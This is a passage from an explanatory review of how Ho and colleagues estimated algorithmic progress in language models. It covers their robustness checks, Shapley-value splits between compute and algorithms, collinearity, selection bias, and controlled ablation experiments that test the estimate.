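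The first few changes make little difference, but some of these checks are weak. The estimated irreducible loss is still zero for WikiText-103 in the NeurIPS version, and it is −0.11 for WikiText-2, although the true value cannot be negative. The fit clearly cannot estimate this term, so the similar doubling time is weak evidence that omitting it does no harm. The effect of vocabulary size is also hard to estimate, because most models on a given benchmark use vocabularies of about the same size.

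In a more informative check, Ho and colleagues sorted the language models by whether they had trained on the benchmark's own text. About 85% had trained on the training portion but not the test portion, about 2% on neither, and the remaining 13% or so on the test portion as well. Training on the test text can make a model look better than it is, and if the practice had become more common over time, the fit would have counted the effect as progress. Using only the 85% gives an estimate of 5.7 months instead of 6.1, so training on the test text does not explain the result.

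To deal with correlation within papers, Ho and colleagues also dropped the limit of three models per paper and estimated the correlation directly. They assumed that the prediction errors of any two models from the same paper have the same correlation ρ and that errors from different papers are independent. They then chose the coefficients and ρ that made the observed errors most probable. For the bootstrap, they resampled whole papers to keep models from the same paper together.

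The estimated correlation ρ was about 0.45, which the study describes as not very strong, but its effect can still be large. At that value, the average error of 14 models from one paper is only about as precise as that of two independent models, and the average error of three is about as precise as that of 1.6. This supports the decision to limit each paper's contribution in the main fit. The medians of 8.1 and 4.5 months are shorter than those of the main fits, but well within their intervals.

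The definition of training data matters far more. The main fit ignores repeated passes through the same text, known as epochs. Ho and colleagues tried replacing D with the number of tokens seen, which is the data set size times the number of epochs. They also tried counting each repeated pass for less than the one before, because other researchers had found that the benefit of repetition drops sharply after about four epochs. They didn't know the number of epochs for roughly 100 models, so they either dropped those models or assumed a single epoch.

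In March the medians for these variants ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months, and Ho and colleagues considered the result robust. With the corrected data they range from 1.7 to 5.8 months, all below the main fit's 6.1 months. One of the intervals includes negative values. A negative doubling time means that efficiency is getting worse, so under that definition the data do not establish any progress.

(Doubling times behave oddly near that point. As the rate of progress falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit, and once the rate turns negative the doubling time jumps to a large negative number. An interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months is hard to read for this reason. An interval for the yearly growth rate would be clearer.)

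There are good reasons to distrust the count of tokens seen. Some of the papers trained for 100 to 1,000 epochs, and a token on its thousandth pass teaches a model much less than a new one. If the number of epochs for such a model is unknown, assuming one could understate its count by a factor of up to 1,000. Ho and colleagues regard the version with diminishing returns as a feasible alternative but kept data set size for its simplicity. With diminishing returns, the median is 5.8 months if they assume one epoch for the unknown models and 3.4 months if they drop them. Some of that difference may come from dropping about 100 models rather than from the definition. Even so, another reasonable way of counting data could give a rate of progress nearly twice as fast.

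### Did the pace change?

To test the assumption of a constant rate, Ho and colleagues added a variable that is 0 for models published before a cut-off year and 1 for the rest. This lets the fit have one doubling time before the cut-off and another after it. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cut-off.

The median doubling time was shorter after the cut-off in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The study found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though the data are too few to rule out a smaller one. The 2017 result is hard to interpret because the transformer appeared that year and could have quickened progress, but data from before 2017 are also sparse, so the earlier rate rests on a small number of models.

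To estimate how fast methods improved apart from the transformer, Ho and colleagues fitted the law only to non-transformer models. The March data gave an estimate of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8, and the corrected data gave a 90% interval from −11.7 to 8.0. These roughly 130 models are too few to show whether there was any progress. The full collection can support one average rate for the whole period, but little more detail.

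### Comparing compute at equal performance

A simpler way to measure progress needs no scaling law. It compares a well-known language model with later ones that have about the same loss on the same benchmark, to see how much less compute the later ones used. Ho and colleagues did this as a cross-check, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date.

In March, Ho and colleagues estimated the doubling time at the performance of three reference models. It was 5.9 months for GPT-2, 14.9 months for Megatron-LM (a transformer from Nvidia) and 6.9 months for Gopher. The main fit gave 8.4 months, which falls within this range, and they took the three figures as broadly supporting it.

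These doubling times are rough, though. The GPT-2 comparison used models with losses between 2.79 and 2.93, and the Megatron-LM comparison used models with losses between 2.87 and 3.06. These ranges overlap, yet one doubling time is 2.5 times the other. If a small change in the target loss can make that much difference, neither figure measures progress at that level precisely. The Gopher comparison used a wider range of losses, from 1.87 to 2.32. Perplexity at the top of that range is 57% higher than at the bottom, so the models do not really have equal performance. All three comparisons also depend on a handful of later models whose compute is known.

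The NeurIPS version has only two comparisons, and both imply slow progress. Ho and colleagues now find 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, a transformer with a simpler way of representing word order. They point out that both figures lie within the 90% interval for the pool. But both are above the 90% interval for specification 7, which ends at 11.3 months, and the ALiBi figure is also above its 95% interval. So in the version with better data, the direct comparisons suggest that progress was about half as fast as the main fit's 6.1 months implies, or slower.

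These comparisons do not refute the main estimate, because they cover only the years from about 2019 and rely on the few models whose loss happens to be near a chosen value. But they favour the pooled estimate of 7.5 months, with its wide interval, over the more precise-looking result from specification 7.

### Errors that the intervals do not cover

The bootstrap intervals reflect how the estimate would vary with a different sample of language models from the same literature. Because they pool results across specifications, they also reflect uncertainty about which specification to use. Separate checks give some evidence about how to define the inputs, but the published interval does not include the effect of counting epochs.

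Pooling the specifications doesn't account for every way the model could be wrong, because they all add a size penalty to a data penalty and describe progress as a smooth function of the date. If that form is wrong, all of them can be wrong in the same direction. According to Epoch AI, there is substantial uncertainty about the best way to model algorithmic progress, and it will be hard to reduce without more and better data.

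The bootstrap likewise doesn't account for a bias that runs through the whole collection of evaluations. It draws every sample from that collection, so the bias is present in every round and doesn't widen the interval. A gradual shift towards more favourable ways of testing would be one such bias.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises another problem. The data of Ho and colleagues record each model's size, training data and date, but do not fully capture the quality of its algorithms, which developers may consider when deciding how much compute to spend. Suppose a laboratory tests two designs on a small scale, finds that one is twice as efficient, and uses only that one for a training run with 100 times the compute. The large model benefits from both its scale and its better design, but the fit has no measure of the design and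 attributes both benefits to scale. Since the doubling time is the benefit of doubling scale divided by the benefit of a year's research, overestimating the benefit of scale makes progress look slower than it was. The bias would point the other way if developers used extra compute to make up for weak designs. More published results of the same kind would narrow the intervals but not remove this bias, because they would not show how each developer chose its compute budget.

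## Dividing the improvement between compute and algorithms

Converting the doubling time of about 8 months into a share of the total improvement also requires knowing how fast physical compute grew and how much algorithms and compute each lowered the loss. Ho and colleagues calculated the share in two ways. The first compares the factors by which algorithms and physical compute multiplied effective compute. The second uses the fitted law to predict perplexity and divides the predicted reduction between algorithms and compute with Shapley values. Compute's share is larger in both, at about 58% with the first method and 75 to 80% with the second over a similar period.

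### Comparing growth factors

By extrapolating their doubling time, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. At 7.5 months per doubling, nine years contain 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. They start in 2014 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. Earlier research found that physical compute doubled about every six months, which they convert into roughly million-fold growth. Multiplying the two factors gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

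Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and the total can be divided on a log scale:

algorithmic share = ln 22,000 / (ln 22,000 + ln 1,000,000) = 10.0 / (10.0 + 13.8) = 42%.

Physical compute gets the other 58%. Counting doublings gives the same result, with 14.4 from algorithms and 19.9 from compute.

The split between compute and algorithms depends on rough inputs. Ho and colleagues put compute's share at slightly under two-thirds, which fits a figure in the NeurIPS version of their paper better than it fits the text. The figure shows physical compute growing 17-million-fold, which would make its share 62%, whereas the six-month doubling time in the text would give only 260,000-fold growth over exactly nine years and a share of 56%. The uncertainty in the doubling time for algorithmic progress matters much more. If compute grew a million-fold, a doubling time of 22 months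 would give algorithms 20% of the total, and one of 2 months would give them 73%.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They would not expect to find one, because early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of compute. Suppose a 2014 model used 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 2023 model that matched it with 22,000 times less would use about 5 × 10¹² FLOP, enough to train 100,000 parameters on 8 million tokens, and researchers have little reason to publish results for a model that small. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence against the estimate, but the 22,000 figure remains an average rate extended over nine years. Ho and colleagues warn that it does not show that a tiny model using modern methods could match a much larger one, since some innovations may help little at small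 scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has since tested the gains experimentally.

The same arithmetic can give a single invention's share of the total. Using a variant of the law with a separate constant for transformers, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The logarithm of 9.6 is about 23% of the logarithm of 22,000, so the transformer would account for nearly a quarter of the algorithmic gains, or about two years of average progress. The interval corresponds to a share of 15% to 35%.

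A more basic limitation of growth factors is that they compare inputs, not performance. They give the right share of the performance gain only if every doubling of effective compute improves performance by the same amount, wherever the doubling comes from, but that isn't true under the fitted law.

### Why the order matters

In the augmented law, scale and time shrink the same two penalties. One year of progress removes 3.5% of the data penalty, so it lowers the loss by less if a larger data set has already shrunk that penalty. Likewise, extra data lowers the loss by less if methods have already improved. The overlap between the two effects can't be attributed specifically to either one.

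Ho and colleagues handle this with Shapley values, as the image study did. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of the same method to economists, who face the problem when they divide, for example, a change in inequality among several causes.

Take scale and time as the two factors, and write L₀ for the initial loss, L_scale and L_time for the loss after only one of them changes, and L_both for the loss after both do. The Shapley value for time is

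½ · [(L₀ − L_time) + (L_scale − L_both)].

The first bracket is the improvement from time when time comes before scaling, and the second is the improvement when time comes after. Ho and colleagues use four factors (parameter scaling, data scaling, parameter efficiency and data efficiency), which can be ordered in 24 ways, so each factor's value is an average over 24 cases. The four values always add up to the total improvement, and two factors with interchangeable effects get equal credit. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this is the only rule that satisfies certain combinations of such requirements.

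### A worked example

The WikiText-103 model from earlier has N₀ parameters, D₀ tokens and a publication date in the reference year. If N and D both increase 100-fold over the next five years, then with the March 2024 coefficients, scaling multiplies the size penalty by 100^−0.068 = 0.73 and the data penalty by 100^−0.040 = 0.83. Five years of progress multiply the size penalty by e^−0.02 = 0.98 and the data penalty by e^−0.18 = 0.84.

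| | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.49 | 2.16 | 4.65 | 105 |
| Scale alone | 1.82 | 1.80 | 3.62 | 37 |
| Time alone | 2.44 | 1.81 | 4.25 | 70 |
| Scale and time | 1.79 | 1.50 | 3.29 | 27 |

Loss falls by 1.37 in total. Time contributes 0.41 of this if we count it before scaling and 0.33 if we count it after. The average is 0.37, so the algorithmic share of the total fall is 27%.

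The same four predictions give other shares if performance is measured differently:

| Measure | Time first | Time last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Reduction in perplexity | 45% | 13.5% | 29% |
| Growth in log effective compute | 34% | 34% | 34% |

Order matters far more for perplexity than for loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the factor that comes first starts from a perplexity of 105 and produces a large drop. If time comes last, it lowers perplexity only from 37 to 27. Averaging the two orders brings the perplexity result close to the loss result, but hides that they differ by more than a factor of three.

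Scaling multiplies effective compute by 10,000 and algorithms multiply it by about 121, regardless of which is applied first. The algorithmic share is higher on this measure because a doubling of effective data counts the same as a doubling of effective parameters. At the starting point, doubling N lowers the loss by 0.11 and doubling D lowers it by 0.06. Nearly all the fitted algorithmic progress is in data efficiency, so counting doublings overstates its effect on the loss.

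Algorithms' share of the performance gain can therefore shrink even when their doubling time gets shorter. With the corrected coefficients from the NeurIPS version, algorithms' share of log effective compute in this example rises from 34% to 41%, but their share of the loss reduction falls from 27% to 25%. This is because the correction made each year of algorithmic progress equivalent to more data but also reduced how much additional data lowers the loss.

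The algorithmic share also depends on how progress is split between parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which the evaluation data barely determine. If the March law had the same doubling time but all its progress were in parameter efficiency, the algorithmic share of the loss reduction would be 39%. Treating parameter efficiency and data efficiency as separate factors also changes the result slightly. Their combined share of the perplexity reduction is 28%, compared with 29% when time is a single factor.

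For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis after converting accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The algorithmic share changed by at most 1.4 percentage points for any pair of models, which suggests that the choice between those two scales matters little. But both calculations average over orders, and the perplexity example shows that such an average can hide large differences between orders.

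### The published shares

Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values for twelve pairs of well-known language models, based on the reduction in predicted perplexity. The table shows three of these pairs in both versions of the study. The RNN is a recurrent neural network from 2012, the LSTM is from 2016, and the transformer, from 2018, was the earliest in their data to use only the text-generating half of the original transformer architecture.

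| Pair and version | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN to GPT-3, March | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| RNN to GPT-3, NeurIPS | 50.2% | 26.0% | omitted | 24.4% |
| LSTM to transformer, March | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| LSTM to transformer, NeurIPS | 82.6% | 0.0% | omitted | 17.9% |
| Transformer to Gopher, March | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
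| Transformer to Gopher, NeurIPS | 61.9% | 25.4% | omitted | 12.9% |

From the RNN to GPT-3, algorithms account for 19% of the predicted improvement in the March version and 24% in the later one. Both are well below the 42% from growth factors, partly because of the lower value of data efficiency, as in the worked example. The pairs also cover different years and different growth in compute. Ho and colleagues say only that the Shapley values weakly support the broader picture that compute contributed more.

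The later version omits parameter efficiency because its share is almost always 0%. That share is probably slightly negative, like the revised coefficient. The other three shares add up to 101.1% for one pair and more than 100% for most of the others, and rounding to one decimal place cannot produce an excess that large.

Both versions summarize the results as 60–95% of the improvement from compute scaling, which includes growth in both parameters and training data, and 5–40% from algorithms. The range reflects the choice of models and is not a confidence interval. Algorithms account for about 5% of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. For the step from the RNN to the LSTM, their share is 41% in the March version and 44% with the corrected data. Each share comes from a single set of fitted coefficients, and the later version calls them "for illustrative purposes only". The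 range does not include uncertainty from the fit.

In the LSTM-to-transformer row, algorithms account for only about a fifth of the improvement, even though the transformer is the best-known invention of the period. The main law has no term for network design, so this share reflects about two years of average algorithmic progress. The separate estimate of a 9.6-fold gain is a better guide to the transformer's value. Data scaling accounts for exactly zero because the calculation uses the same amount of training data for both models.

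The choice of which models to compare matters just as much for image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the share of improvement due to algorithms falls from 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the later classifier BiT-L.

For newer language models, the split between compute and algorithms depends heavily on which models are compared. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. The effects of compute, release period and developer add up on the log-odds scale they use, so the order in which the effects are counted does not matter. For the best-scoring models, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared algorithmic progress gave a factor of 7.5, and the part of the top model's score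 that they attribute to scaling rose from 77% to 88%. For the smallest models from major developers that could score 15%, the compute needed fell 50-fold and the part attributed to scaling shrank. These scaling percentages are not directly comparable with the Shapley shares, because they describe the level of one model's score rather than the change between two models.

### Why the algorithmic share fell

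In the NeurIPS version, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from the 2012 RNN to the 2016 LSTM, about 32% from the same RNN to the 2018 transformer, and 22% from the RNN to Gopher. Ho and colleagues conclude that the relative contribution of algorithms declined, at least among models near the state of the art.

This can happen without any slowdown in innovation. Take the worked example again and keep the five years of algorithmic progress fixed, but vary how much N and D grow in that time:

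| Growth in N and in D | Loss reduction from algorithms | Total loss reduction | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.39 | 0.92 | 42% |
| 100-fold | 0.37 | 1.37 | 27% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.35 | 1.76 | 20% |

The algorithmic share halves between the first row and the last because scaling lowers the loss by more in the last row. Algorithms lower it by almost the same amount in both.

Ho and colleagues favour this explanation, and their online summary dates the acceleration in compute scaling to around 2018. They also considered whether the transformer was a pivotal invention followed by lesser ones, or whether innovation has been slowing for a long time. They find both explanations less convincing because they found no slowdown after 2018, though their test could have detected only a large change of pace.

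The shares cannot show whether innovation slowed, because they are calculated from a law that assumes a constant rate of progress. They differ between pairs of models because of how many years separate the models and how much N and D grew. GPT-2 followed the 2018 transformer by about a year, which left little time for algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for 5% of the improvement. Gopher came about three years after the same transformer, and algorithms account for 13%. Taken at face value, these two results would suggest that algorithms were becoming more important.

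As further support, Ho and colleagues report that compute grew on average by 2% a year between the RNN and GPT-2 and by 9% a year between the transformer and GPT-3. These cannot be ordinary growth rates of compute, because compute that doubles every six months grows by 300% a year. They may describe growth in the logarithm of compute, in which case the comparison still suggests faster scaling.

### What a share means

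Under one fitted law, algorithms account for 24% of the predicted improvement from the RNN to GPT-3. This does not mean that the field would have made 76% of the progress without better algorithms. The 24% is based on a Shapley value, which averages the improvement from algorithmic progress over every order in which the factors can be added. Under the law, removing algorithmic progress would lose the improvement it adds when added last.

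In the worked example, the average algorithmic share of the perplexity reduction is 29%. Scaling without the five years of algorithmic progress would lower perplexity from 105 to 37, which is 86.5% of the full reduction. The algorithmic progress alone would lower it to 70, or 45% of the full reduction. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some of the improvement could have come from either source. The Shapley value divides that overlap evenly between the two factors, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

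Both calculations also assume that one factor could change while the other stayed the same. In practice, better methods may have allowed developers to make good use of more compute. Ho and colleagues argue that if the transformer made large amounts of compute easier to use, then some of the improvement credited to scaling depended on it. Without the transformer, models might have been less efficient and training runs smaller, but the algorithmic share counts only the lost efficiency.

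## Why time and compute are hard to tell apart

Both ways of calculating the shares depend on the fitted coefficients, which are hard to estimate because newer language models tend to be larger. A typical model from 2021 used better methods and far more compute than one from 2015. If compute had always grown at the same rate as methods improved, no statistical analysis could separate their effects, because any division of the credit would fit the results equally well. Statisticians call this collinearity, and Ho and colleagues list it among the limitations of their study.

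The effects of time and compute can be estimated separately only because compute did not rise at exactly the same pace every year. Researchers train both small and large models each year, and comparing models from the same year shows the effect of scale. The more compute varies within a year, the more precise the estimates are. In a regression on two variables with a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on each coefficient is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the variables were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 7 times as wide.

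### One total, several divisions

A simplified law that uses only compute and time shows how much this matters:

ln(reducible loss) = a − b ln C − g t

Here t is time in years, b is the compute exponent, g is the yearly fall due to better methods, and a is a constant. As in the full law, the rate of algorithmic progress is g/b, the benefit of time divided by the benefit of scale, so a year of progress multiplies effective compute by e^(g/b).

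Suppose the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by 0.123 a year in total and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models. Many pairs of b and g then satisfy b ln 4.1 + g = 0.123. The table gives three illustrative pairs, which are not estimates from the data.

| b | Yearly fall from compute | Yearly fall from methods, g | Algorithmic gain per year | Doubling time |
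|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 5.3-fold | 5 months |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 2.9-fold | 8 months |
| 0.07 | 0.099 | 0.024 | 1.4-fold | 24 months |

All three rows describe the same overall trend, but over nine years their algorithmic gains would compound to about 3 million-fold, 13,000-fold and 23-fold. The result is so sensitive to b because b affects it twice. A higher b leaves less of the fall for g to explain and makes each unit of g equivalent to less compute. If b were 0.087, compute would explain the whole trend and there would be no algorithmic progress.

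Only comparisons between models of different sizes from the same period can show which row is right. For example, one model might have a loss of 3.00, all of it reducible, and a larger model from the same year might use ten times the compute. The larger model's loss should be 0.26 lower if b is 0.04 and 0.45 lower if b is 0.07. These predictions differ by 0.18 nats, which is less than the typical error of about 0.22 nats when Ho and colleagues' law predicts a single model's loss, so it takes many such comparisons to tell the two values apart.

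*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure productivity as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise estimated as what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so any error in estimating that effect also changes the estimate of progress.

### The coefficients in the actual fit

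The law that Ho and colleagues fitted has two time coefficients, and neither is statistically significant on its own. In the March 2024 version, the 95% interval for α_year runs from −0.058 to 0.032, and the interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080. The fit therefore does not establish that researchers learned to use parameters better, or that they learned to use data better.

It gives better evidence that they improved at least one of the two. The two coefficients tend to offset each other, so their sum is estimated more precisely than either one, and it was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 bootstrap samples. Ho and colleagues make the stronger claim that the doubling time for effective compute is always positive. Both can be true because effective compute grows at the rate α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data, which gives β_year more weight. With the March exponents, an α_year of −0.04 and a β_year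 of 0.03 have a negative sum but still imply growth of about 0.16 a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's authors, also reports that small changes to the optimisation setup sometimes moved most of the gains from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the estimate for compute as a whole was much more stable.

That combined rate still has the scaling exponents in its denominators, and these are far from the ones Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Ho and colleagues describe their loss as falling roughly as C^(−1/20), compared with an exponent of around 0.3 for Hoffmann and colleagues. Both figures are closer to the exponents for parameters or data than to one for compute. When a developer doubles compute and divides it well between N and D, each grows by less than a factor of two, so the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β). This gives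 0.154 for the Hoffmann constants and 0.025 for the March fit. The Hoffmann exponent is about six times as large in both comparisons.

Much of the gap may come from the irreducible loss, which the March fit leaves out. The Hoffmann law's effective compute exponent, measured against the whole loss, is about 0.09 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 0.03 at 10²² FLOP. Most of the models with known compute lie between those budgets, where the March exponent is too low by a factor of 1.3 to 3.4. An error of that size still matters, since raising b from 0.04 to 0.07 in the illustration reduced the yearly gain from 5.3-fold to 1.4-fold.

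### The compute-only specification

Ho and colleagues also fitted a law that replaces N and D with their product, much like the simplified one above. It gave a compute exponent of 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012, and a doubling time of 1 to 5 months. With an exponent this small, scale appears to have almost no effect, so even a small yearly improvement is equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

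They rejected this specification for two reasons besides its implausible results. First, it treats parameters and data as perfect substitutes. A model with a single parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would have the same predicted loss as one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens, because the product is the same. In the original law, a shortage of either keeps the loss high no matter how much there is of the other. The difference matters in practice because the ratio of parameters to tokens varies widely in their collection.

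The second reason is that the compute-only formula has the wrong dependence on compute. If N and D grow together and have the same exponent α, the reducible loss falls as C^(−α/2) under the original law but as C^(−α) under the compute-only formula. Fitting the compute-only formula to the same data would therefore halve the exponent, from about 0.05 to 0.025, but this doesn't explain a drop to 0.004.

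The specification also predicts very badly. Its average squared error in cross-validation is about 0.72, compared with 0.049 for specification 7 and at most 0.067 for the laws with no progress. The variance of the losses is only about 0.54, judging by how much of it specification 7 explains, so guessing the average loss every time would do better. Since the formula contains constants that allow that guess, the optimiser may simply have failed to find a good fit. Ho and colleagues were right to discard the result, but it is weak evidence about compute-only laws in general. (According to Epoch AI, Whitfill later found a bug in the study's code, though it hardly changed the published numbers.)

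### Selection bias

Collinearity makes an estimate imprecise without pushing it in a particular direction. The selection bias that Whitfill describes, mentioned earlier, does push it in one. Whitfill's version of the law lets methods differ between developers at the same date. It adds a term ε to the growth of data efficiency, and another to that of parameter efficiency:

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · (Y − Y₀) + ε)

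ε is positive for a developer whose methods are better than is typical for the date and negative for one whose methods are worse. The fit has no data on ε, although developers may take it into account when they choose D.

To find the resulting bias, Whitfill simplifies the law by assuming unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

A fit without the last term gives part of its effect to D. In a large sample, the estimated exponent approaches

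β · (1 + Cov(ln D, ε) / V),

where Cov is the covariance and V is the variance of ln D around its time trend. A positive covariance therefore makes the exponent too high and algorithmic progress look too slow, and a negative one does the opposite. (The result requires that data sets grew over time, that data and research both help, and that the covariance is not too negative.) Collinearity makes this bias worse, because when data-set size varies little within a year, V is small and a given covariance has a larger effect.

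In the compute illustration, suppose b is really 0.05, so the true algorithmic gain is 2.9-fold a year. If developers with ten times the compute of others in the same year also tend to have methods that are twice as efficient, the fit would give a b of 0.065 and a gain of 1.6-fold a year. If their methods tend to be half as efficient, the fit would give a b of 0.035 and a gain of 8.2-fold a year.

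Whitfill sees arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation between data set size and algorithm quality. The companies with the largest data sets may also have the best algorithms, since good data engineering tends to go with good research. But a company with much better algorithms may already have the leading model with a modest amount of data, and so have little reason to scale further.

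In a simulation, Whitfill used the actual dates and data-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection to generate artificial losses, with a β of 0.37 and a true rate of progress of 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93%, close to the rate in the March fit, when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much ε varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so the simulation shows that the bias could be large but doesn't measure its actual size.

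### How large a correction?

Whitfill also offers a rough correction, which replaces the March fit's β of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, this makes the estimated rate about nine times lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports this as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude. The reduction applies to the yearly growth rate, which compounds, so the 22,000-fold gain since 2014 would become a gain of about 3-fold.

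The irreducible loss is again one good reason not to use the factor of nine as an estimate. With unlimited parameters, the total loss under the law that gives 0.37 would fall with an effective exponent of about 0.13 at a billion tokens and below 0.04 at 100 billion. Some of the discrepancy would therefore exist even without selection.

The calculation also changes β but leaves β_year at its fitted value. If growth in data explains more of the fall in loss, better methods explain less, so β_year has to shrink. By the formulas in Whitfill's appendix, a true β of 0.37 would imply negative progress if the data sets in the collection grew by more than about 12% a year. They probably grew faster than that, since training compute doubled about every six months over the period. But negative progress is hard to believe, so the two exponents probably cannot simply be exchanged.

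Selection alone would also have to be extreme to turn 0.37 into 0.04. A developer with ten times as much data as others in the same year would have to be using methods nearly eight times less data-efficient. Research laboratories seem unlikely to differ in this way, but some of the apparent difference could come from how the collection defines data. Many models with small data sets trained on the benchmark's own training text, which resembles the test text more closely than ordinary web text does. They may also have trained on it hundreds of times, although D counts it only once. Both the resemblance and the repetition make small data sets look unusually efficient.

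The choice of training text can have a large effect on perplexity. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a training set of the same size. Algorithmic progress that lowers perplexity by about 10% a year would take nearly four years to produce the same drop.

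Whitfill calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The Epoch AI essay accepts that labs differ in their methods, says that growth rates might be as much as nine times slower, and calls the objection potentially devastating. It still considers progress of several times a year more likely, partly because different approaches give similar results. That agreement makes errors specific to one data set or formula less of a concern, but Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all of these approaches, most of which use published models.

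### What the robustness checks can answer

Ho and colleagues' best reply is that the doubling time stayed within a fairly narrow range when they changed the sample, the treatment of vocabulary or the irreducible loss. But none of these checks measures ε, though two others come closer to doing so.

One variant of the model has a separate constant for transformers, which lets the fit account for an important part of a developer's method. Its March coefficients imply a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with 8.7 for the main specification, even though the variant counts the transformer's own gain separately. The data exponent falls from 0.040 to 0.029, as expected if transformers tended to have more data and the main fit attributed some of their advantage to scale. Selection would then have made progress look too slow. However, the evidence is weak because the parameter exponent moves the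 other way and the intervals for both time coefficients include zero.

The check for correlated errors within papers found a correlation of about 0.45. This suggests that unobserved differences between research groups are large, as Whitfill assumes. The check corrects the estimate for these shared errors but treats them as unrelated to scale, which Whitfill disputes. A better test would give each paper its own constant and estimate the exponents only from differences between models in the same paper, but few papers contain enough comparable models for that.

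Cross-validation cannot remove the bias either. In the earlier example, developers with ten times the compute had methods that were twice as efficient, so the fit found a b of 0.065 instead of 0.05. If the researchers leave one model out and predict its loss, 0.065 gives the better prediction, because a developer that used more compute probably had better methods too. The wrong exponent gives worse predictions only for what one developer's method would achieve with ten times the compute, and predicting the loss of left-out models doesn't test that.

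Researchers also use compute to find better methods, and better exponents would not settle how much algorithmic progress depends on it. One participant in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's image study, argues that algorithmic progress comes from running many experiments that use compute, and would stagnate if compute did. Another replies that most of these experiments are small, so halting the largest training runs would do little to slow algorithmic progress. The fitted law cannot settle this disagreement because it includes the compute for each model's training run but not the compute used to discover its methods.

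### The missing combinations

To separate the two effects, researchers need models that are rare in the published record, where most older methods appear at small scale and most newer ones at large scale. Training an old method with a modern compute budget would show the effect of scale alone, and training a new method with an old budget would show the effect of better methods alone. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, since published results do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had used ten times the compute with the techniques of the time.

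Developers have little reason to fill these gaps. A large run with outdated methods wastes money, and according to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down. Newer collections have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, had too few starting models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

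Published results could still help if some factor changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their methods. Economists call such a factor an instrument, and Whitfill suggests looking for one. A lottery for time on a public supercomputer would be an example, because the winners would get more compute for reasons unrelated to their algorithms.

Whitfill also suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also favour experiments, because researchers who analyse statistics on published papers can't control which algorithms and data the developers used. They warn that few organisations have enough compute to test an innovation at the scale of the largest models.

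## Testing the estimate with controlled experiments

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained some of the missing combinations themselves. They trained old and new designs on the same text and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Because they set the design and the compute independently, their results avoid the selection bias that affects published models. They then combined the gains from individual inventions and compared the total with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from their doubling time. The main weakness is that their largest model has 29 million parameters, so most of the final total comes from extrapolation.

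### Changing one component at a time

An ablation experiment changes one component of a model and leaves the rest alone. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, trying at least three learning rates. They measured the compute-equivalent gain of each newer component at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This loss is very high, a perplexity of about 200.

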